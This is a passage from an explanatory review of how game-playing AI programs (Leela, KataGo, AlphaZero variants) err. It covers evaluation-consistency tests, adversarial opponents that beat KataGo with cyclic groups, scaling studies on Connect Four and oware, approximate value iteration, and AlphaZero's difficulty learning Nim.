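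More search reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of recommended moves without search, and after 0.03% with 3,200 simulations. These percentages depend on how the positions were chosen. When Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the contradiction, it found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. Stockfish also produced contradictions in all four tests, but its figures can't be compared directly with Leela's because its evaluations reach +1 or −1 more readily.

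### What a contradiction proves

Suppose two positions have the same exact value V, and an engine gives them evaluations v₁ and v₂. Then

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ |v₁ − V| + |v₂ − V|

The two errors must add up to at least the difference between the evaluations. If the engine gives +0.9 and +0.1, at least one evaluation is off by 0.4 or more. The second has the larger error if the position is won, the first does if it is drawn, and both are badly wrong if it is lost. The contradiction doesn't show which result is correct.

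The forced-move test also checks whether an evaluation accurately forecasts self-play results. A player with only one legal move will play it in every game, so the average result must be the same before and after the move, however badly the program plays. But unequal evaluations of a position and its rotation could both be accurate forecasts, because the program might play the rotated position worse and win fewer games from it.

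An engine can pass all these tests and still be wrong. For example, an engine that evaluated every position as a draw would always be consistent. KataGo would probably also pass the recommended-move test on problem C.3, because it gives White about a one-third chance of winning both before and after the losing move it prefers.

Researchers could measure how much these tests miss by running them on chess endgames with seven pieces or fewer. The tablebases would show which evaluation in each contradictory pair was worse and how many errors produced no contradiction. The positions Fluri and colleagues used have too many pieces for the complete tablebases.

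### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

An opponent that looks for ways to exploit a program's mistakes can also reveal them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to win against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

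Their first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game then ended while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Haque and colleagues attribute the weakness to a programmer's oversight that was easy to fix.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained another opponent against it. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, more than KataGo needs to beat any human. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits.

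The trained opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges these rings, called *cyclic groups*. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

### Defences that stopped only the known attack

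In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with cyclic groups as starting points for a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%. KataGo soon learned to beat the opponent that had exposed the weakness. But Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further, and it began to win again with a slightly different cyclic group.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first alternated between training an opponent and training a defended version of KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings.

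The table shows how often newly trained or retrained opponents won with cyclic attacks. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
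| Training on cyclic positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the opponents and the amount of training differed. More search helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the opponent with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per search.

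Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in that network. Their opponent got KataGo to give up two stones when the rule against repeating a position stopped it from capturing back. This opponent won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse against deeper searches.

The transformer's losses show that the cyclic weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that always plays a copy of itself may seldom encounter large rings, and if both copies misjudge them in the same way, neither learns to exploit the error. Training on such positions helped, but the networks didn't generalise well from one kind of ring to another, even though people see little difference between them.

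The May 2024 network is the newest in these tests, so the win rates may not apply to later networks. They are also weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in normal games, because the opponents steer towards positions it misjudges.

An unsuccessful attack also doesn't show that a program is safe. In three of the nine rounds, the trained opponent did poorly against the version of KataGo it was meant to beat, but the opponent from the final round beat all three of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

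### Finding the mistake in a lost game

A loss proves that a program made a mistake only if its starting position wasn't already lost. Nobody knows the exact value of the starting position on a 19-by-19 board. But a program that loses once with each color under the same rules and komi must have made a mistake in at least one of the games, because the starting position cannot be lost for both players.

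Handicap games show why the starting position matters. In 2026, Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* called it the first match between the top human player and a program known to be superhuman. If the handicap gave Shin a winning position, KataGo could have lost both games without making a mistake, and Shin must have made at least one mistake in the game he lost.

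In the games Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo usually gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. The final result doesn't show whether KataGo was already losing when it was that confident, which would make the estimate wrong, or was still winning and made a mistake later.

Someone who knows Go can often find the error by working back from the capture to see when KataGo could last have saved its stones. This works because cyclic groups are easy for people to judge. Finding the error would be much harder in problem C.3, where one point decides the game and its value depends on how all the areas fit together. Without the solver's answer, even an expert might accept KataGo's estimate that White is probably losing.

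## Programs trained from scratch on small solved games

Leela and KataGo trained on full-sized games with mixed targets, which makes the causes of their errors hard to identify. On a small solved game, a researcher can train a program from random weights, choose the training target for its value estimate, and check that estimate against the exact value of any position.

### Connect Four and its answer key

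In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and a full grid without such a line is a draw.

James Allen solved Connect Four in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. The first player wins by starting in the center. In 1995 John Tromp completed a table of all positions after eight plies. A search can solve later positions in seconds, so the table and search together were effectively a strong solution.

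*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a program that built a complete table by finding all the positions that can occur at each ply, then working backwards from full grids. The program stored the positions as binary decision diagrams, the compressed charts that Hurd used for chess endgames. Böck described each position with 50 yes-or-no variables, compared with 85 for an earlier team. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the table takes up 89.6 GB. A different method from 2014 would have needed an estimated 93 days and 192 GB.

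The table gives only the result of each position, so Böck added an alpha-beta search to find the fastest win. Using the table, the search took 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player can win in 41 plies.

### Near-perfect play with inaccurate values

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs of different sizes on Connect Four. They used simple networks whose hidden layers had 4 to 256 units each. Every program ran 300 search simulations per move and trained for 10,000 steps. They repeated each training run six times. Their settings imply about 65 million self-play positions per run, or roughly 2.6 million games.

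Doubling the number of weights added about 106 Elo points, enough for the larger network to score 65% against the smaller one. This trend held until play was nearly perfect, with the largest networks coming within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. A 10-point lead corresponds to a score of 51.4%. Since the first player can always win, a program that starts half the games can come this close to the solver only by winning nearly every game it starts.

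The trend was almost the same in Pentago. Players place marbles on a 6-by-6 board, rotating one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. A position can have up to 288 legal moves, compared with seven in Connect Four. Geoffrey Irving strongly solved Pentago in 2014 and found that the first player wins. The largest networks came close to the level of a benchmark player that used Irving's results for the first 18 plies. After that, the benchmark used a trained program with ten times the usual search, so the comparison with perfect play is less exact than in Connect Four.

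Neumann and Gros also tested the Connect Four networks without search, on positions from random games. The error in the value estimates hardly changed with network size, falling slightly and then rising again, even though the larger networks played far better. Random games contain many positions that a strong program would avoid, so a network can evaluate them badly and still win its matches.

The policy improved with size but remained far from the solver's choices. The gap doesn't show how many mistakes it made, because the test counted only the fastest wins and the slowest losses as correct.

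### Common and rare positions

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, returned to the same Connect Four networks and counted how often each position occurred in self-play. When they ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, and it also describes how often words occur in a language. If α is 1 and a program plays 2.6 million games, the starting position occurs 2.6 million times, the position at rank 1,000 about 2,600 times, and the one at rank 100,000 only about 26 times. Random play produces a similar pattern, so most of it comes from the way the game branches.

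They then compared the networks' value estimates with the solver's answers. The average error was higher for rarer positions. Larger networks were more accurate on the self-play positions as a whole, but the earlier test had found almost no improvement on positions from random games, which were outside the programs' usual play.

The result supports the idea that training leaves more errors in rare positions. In Haque's chess endgames, positions at rare decision depths could also have been unusually difficult. In Connect Four, the rare positions were easier for the solver because they usually come later in the game, but the networks judged them less accurately.

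Frequency may not be the only cause, however. Common positions tend to come early, and in many of them the first player may still have the win. A network could get those right by learning which player started, without learning much else about the position. Changing how often positions appear in training would better test the effect of frequency. Neumann and Gros cite a chess experiment in which another team did this, training networks on engine-evaluated positions from human games. The networks solved more puzzles when every position was equally likely to appear in training than when common positions appeared more often.

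Neumann and Gros also measured how often the Connect Four programs chose a move that kept the win or draw, excluding lost positions. They plot the results as curves without listing the percentages. The chance of a correct move stayed about the same when they made move selection moderately more random, and fell only when they increased the randomness further.

### When larger networks played worse

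In checkers and in oware, a close relative of awari, the programs' ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros had seen this in oware in 2022 and suspected that the way they represented the board was the cause. Their later work suggests that the cause was how often positions occurred.

Captures gradually empty the board in both oware and checkers, so many games end in the same few positions. There are only 1,728 ways to place three seeds on an oware board, ignoring the score, and only 992 checkers positions with two kings. When oware positions are ranked by how often they occur, the most common are openings, but from about rank 164 onwards, more than 80% are late positions with few seeds left.

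Larger oware networks predicted results better from late positions but worse from early ones. During training, the largest network's predictions for early positions improved at first and then got worse. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this is because the results of early positions change as the program gets stronger, while those of late positions stay nearly the same. A large network may learn many of the late positions and then fail to adjust to the changes in the early ones. Leaving late positions out of training didn't solve the problem.

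The oware errors measure the difference between a network's prediction and the result of a self-play game. A larger error could mean that the network had become worse at predicting its own games, but it doesn't show how far the network's estimates were from the exact values. The awari database could provide those values if someone trained the programs under the rules the database uses.

### Learning from the next move

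AlphaZero learns the value of a position from the final result, which includes every later mistake. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared this with learning from the positions one move ahead. Their alternative, approximate value iteration (AVI), works as follows:

1. The program makes every legal move from a position and asks the current network to evaluate the result.
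2. It reverses the sign of each value, because the opponent moves next.
3. It takes the largest of these numbers as the training target for the original position.

Suppose the program has two moves, and the network evaluates the resulting positions as −0.9 and +0.2 for the opponent. The AVI target is +0.9. If the program plays the worse move and loses, AlphaZero's target for the position is −1, but the AVI target doesn't change. AVI's disadvantage is that any error in the network's evaluation of the next positions enters the target directly.

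Boige and colleagues trained AlphaZero and AVI on Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, using the same basic network and number of training positions. Each network went through 2.4 million updates. AlphaZero ran 32 to 512 simulations per move, while AVI looked only one move ahead. The researchers checked the estimates against solvers' exact answers for 3,000 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions.

AVI learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games. More search during training improved AlphaZero's values, but they were still less accurate than AVI's even with 512 simulations. All 20 of AVI's training runs in each game remained stable, although the researchers had reason to expect instability because AVI learns from its own estimates.

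The programs also played full games against perfect solvers, which showed how often each got a worse result than perfect play would have given from the starting position. In Connect Four, AVI came close to the best AlphaZero versions, and in Hex it did better than all of them. On a scale from −1 to +1, AVI scored −0.09 against the 512-simulation version of AlphaZero in Connect Four, a slight loss, and +0.38 in Hex.

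In another test, they kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced its value estimates with AVI's. The program then made fewer errors in both games at every search budget. This is good evidence that inaccurate value estimates had caused some of AlphaZero's errors.

The training target may not have caused the whole difference. AVI chose a random move 30% of the time during self-play, so it may have trained on a wider range of positions. That could have helped it on the test positions, especially those from random play. To isolate the target's effect, researchers would have to train both methods on the same positions.

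### The rule for winning Nim

Nim has a much simpler solution than Connect Four, but AlphaZero-type programs have had more trouble learning it. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule that gives the value of any position in Nim. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and checks whether each column contains an odd or an even number of ones, an operation programmers call *exclusive-or*. The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of ones, and otherwise loses.

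Here is the calculation for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2, even | 1, odd | 2, even |

Only the twos column is odd, so a winning move has to change only that digit in one heap. This would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6 or 5 into 7. A move can only make a heap smaller, so the only winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The opponent then faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with every column even.

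When every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd, and the next player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making them all even takes the last counter.

### Where learning stopped

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-type program on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. In an *impartial* game, such as Nim, both players have the same moves available in every position. The network was a small LSTM with 128 hidden units, which reads its input one symbol at a time. The program appears to have played 100 games between updates, or 50,000 games over the 500 rounds of training on five heaps.

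The table shows how often the network's value estimate had the right sign, positive for a win and negative for a loss. The share of won positions follows from Bouton's rule.

| Heaps at the start | Legal positions | Positions won for the player to move | Simulations per move | Correct value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90.0% | 50 | about 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 92.5% | 60 | over 60% |
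| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 93.6% | 100 | about 50% |

The policy had the same difficulty with larger boards. Its first choice was correct in roughly 40% of positions with five heaps, but was little better than random with seven. The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stopped rising after about 420 rounds.

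Zhou and Riis compare the value estimates with random guessing, which would be right half the time. But most Nim positions are won, so a network that called every position a win would be right 90% of the time with five heaps. The network's 90% accuracy on the five-heap board is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the rule. For the larger boards, they tested 10,000 random positions. If these were typical of all legal positions, the network did much worse than if it had always predicted a win.

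Every self-play game has one winner and one loser, so the network is trained on about as many losses as wins, even though most legal positions are wins for the player to move. If neither player plays well, the average result from most positions is close to zero. The network's estimates for the moves from the seven-heap starting position were also near zero. They may have been reasonable forecasts of the results of its own games, but they gave the search almost no help.

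Three moves win from that starting position: reducing the 9 to 6, the 11 to 4 or the 13 to 2. The policy gave all legal moves similar probabilities. After more than four million simulations, reducing the 11 to 4 had received 1.15% of the visits and reducing the 13 to 2 had received 0.65%. For the heap of nine, Zhou and Riis list removing seven counters as the winning move, but by Bouton's rule the player has to remove three.

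A policy that is confident in a wrong move can hinder the search more than an uncertain one. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move reduces the 9 to 2. The policy gave 97.4% to reducing it to 1, which loses. The value estimate after that move was −0.99, so the network correctly rated it as losing, but the search still didn't find the win. The percentages imply that the search visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. That one visit probably returned a poor value, since a good one would have led the search to try the move again.

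Search corrected a wrong policy on a six-heap board. The winning move took all ten counters from the largest heap, but the policy ranked four losing moves above it. The winning move had only about three visits after 1,024 simulations, but it had 53.7% of the visits after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

### The parity explanation and its alternatives

Zhou and Riis blame *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. Changing one digit changes the parity of its column, so the network has to take every heap into account. Neural networks are known to have trouble learning parity from examples, and Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels could reduce the networks' performance to guessing. In self-play, these errors can reinforce themselves, because poor estimates lead to poor moves and the results of those games provide poor training targets.

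They distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an *expert*, which plays correctly in every position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move removes a single counter, so neither player can change the result. A program can become a champion by memorising one move. To be an expert, it must also choose correctly when the heap of two remains and some of the others are gone. It should take both counters if an even number of single-counter heaps remain, but only one if the number is odd.

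The trained programs showed some of this difference. On the starting boards with five and six heaps, the policy assigned probabilities of 97.9% and 92.8% to a winning move, but it made many errors in later positions.

To test their explanation, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. On the five-heap board, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's result. AlphaZero's training method could therefore teach many of the right moves when the program didn't have to generalise from one position to another. The table's value estimates were no better than the network's.

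In another version of the game, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The program learned this version within ten rounds, using the same network. The change removed the need for parity, but it also made the whole game much easier, because the best strategy is always to take a single counter, which leaves the player with as many future moves as possible. The program's success therefore doesn't show that parity was the only difficulty in ordinary Nim.

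The amount of training may also have mattered. If the seven-heap program played 100 games per round, it had played about 42,000 games when its rating stopped rising. If those games were as long as the average random game, they contained about 670,000 positions, roughly one for each legal position on the board. Neumann and Gros used about 60 times as many games for Connect Four. The Nim search also had only 100 simulations to divide among 49 opening moves. A table trained under these conditions might also have failed with seven heaps, but the researchers tested a table only with five.

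A different network might learn more from the same games. The order of the heaps doesn't matter in Nim, but an LSTM reads them in sequence and has to learn that the order is irrelevant. Zhou and Riis suggest trying networks that ignore the order by design. They also point to PonderNet, a network that can use more computation on harder inputs. It learned parity almost perfectly, but they expect its computation to grow steeply as the inputs become more complex.

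AVI, the method that Boige and colleagues tested in 2026, could address another part of the problem. Once the network correctly evaluates small lost Nim positions, AVI can use them to identify wins one move earlier, much as retrograde analysis does. Later blunders would then no longer turn those wins into losses in the training data. The network would still have to learn how the values depend on the heaps. The study didn't include Nim.

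### How much Nim resembles other games

Knowing only part of a Nim position is little help in telling who is winning. If every heap contains at most one counter, for example, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd, so someone who can see all but one of the heaps cannot tell who is winning. In chess, we can usually tell that a player with an extra queen is winning, even if we don't know where one of the pawns is. A network can use many such clues in chess, so a failure on seven-heap Nim doesn't mean that the same kind of program would fail in chess endgames.

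Zhou and Riis tested a strong Leela network on a chess pawn position designed to work like Nim with heaps of three and two, in which a player may take only one or two counters at a time. The policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value estimates were right, at −0.632 after the losing move and +0.806 after the winning one, so the search corrected the policy after a few simulations. On the seven-heap board, neither the policy nor the value estimates could guide the search in this way.

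The Go endgames used to test KataGo are a closer comparison. They come from the same branch of mathematics, and the right move can depend on all the unfinished areas together. In problem C.3, KataGo gave winning and losing moves almost the same chance of success, as the Nim network did with seven heaps. But KataGo solved most of the other problems, so a learned evaluation can sometimes handle a game whose parts interact this way.

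Results on Connect Four and Hex may apply better to ordinary games than results on Nim, which depends more completely on parity. But they come from small boards and, for Connect Four, from simple networks. Boige and colleagues also trained AVI on Othello and 9-by-9 Go, where its values made an existing AlphaZero program stronger with the same amount of search. They haven't tried it on chess or full-sized Go, and matches on the larger boards cannot show how close the values are to the exact ones.
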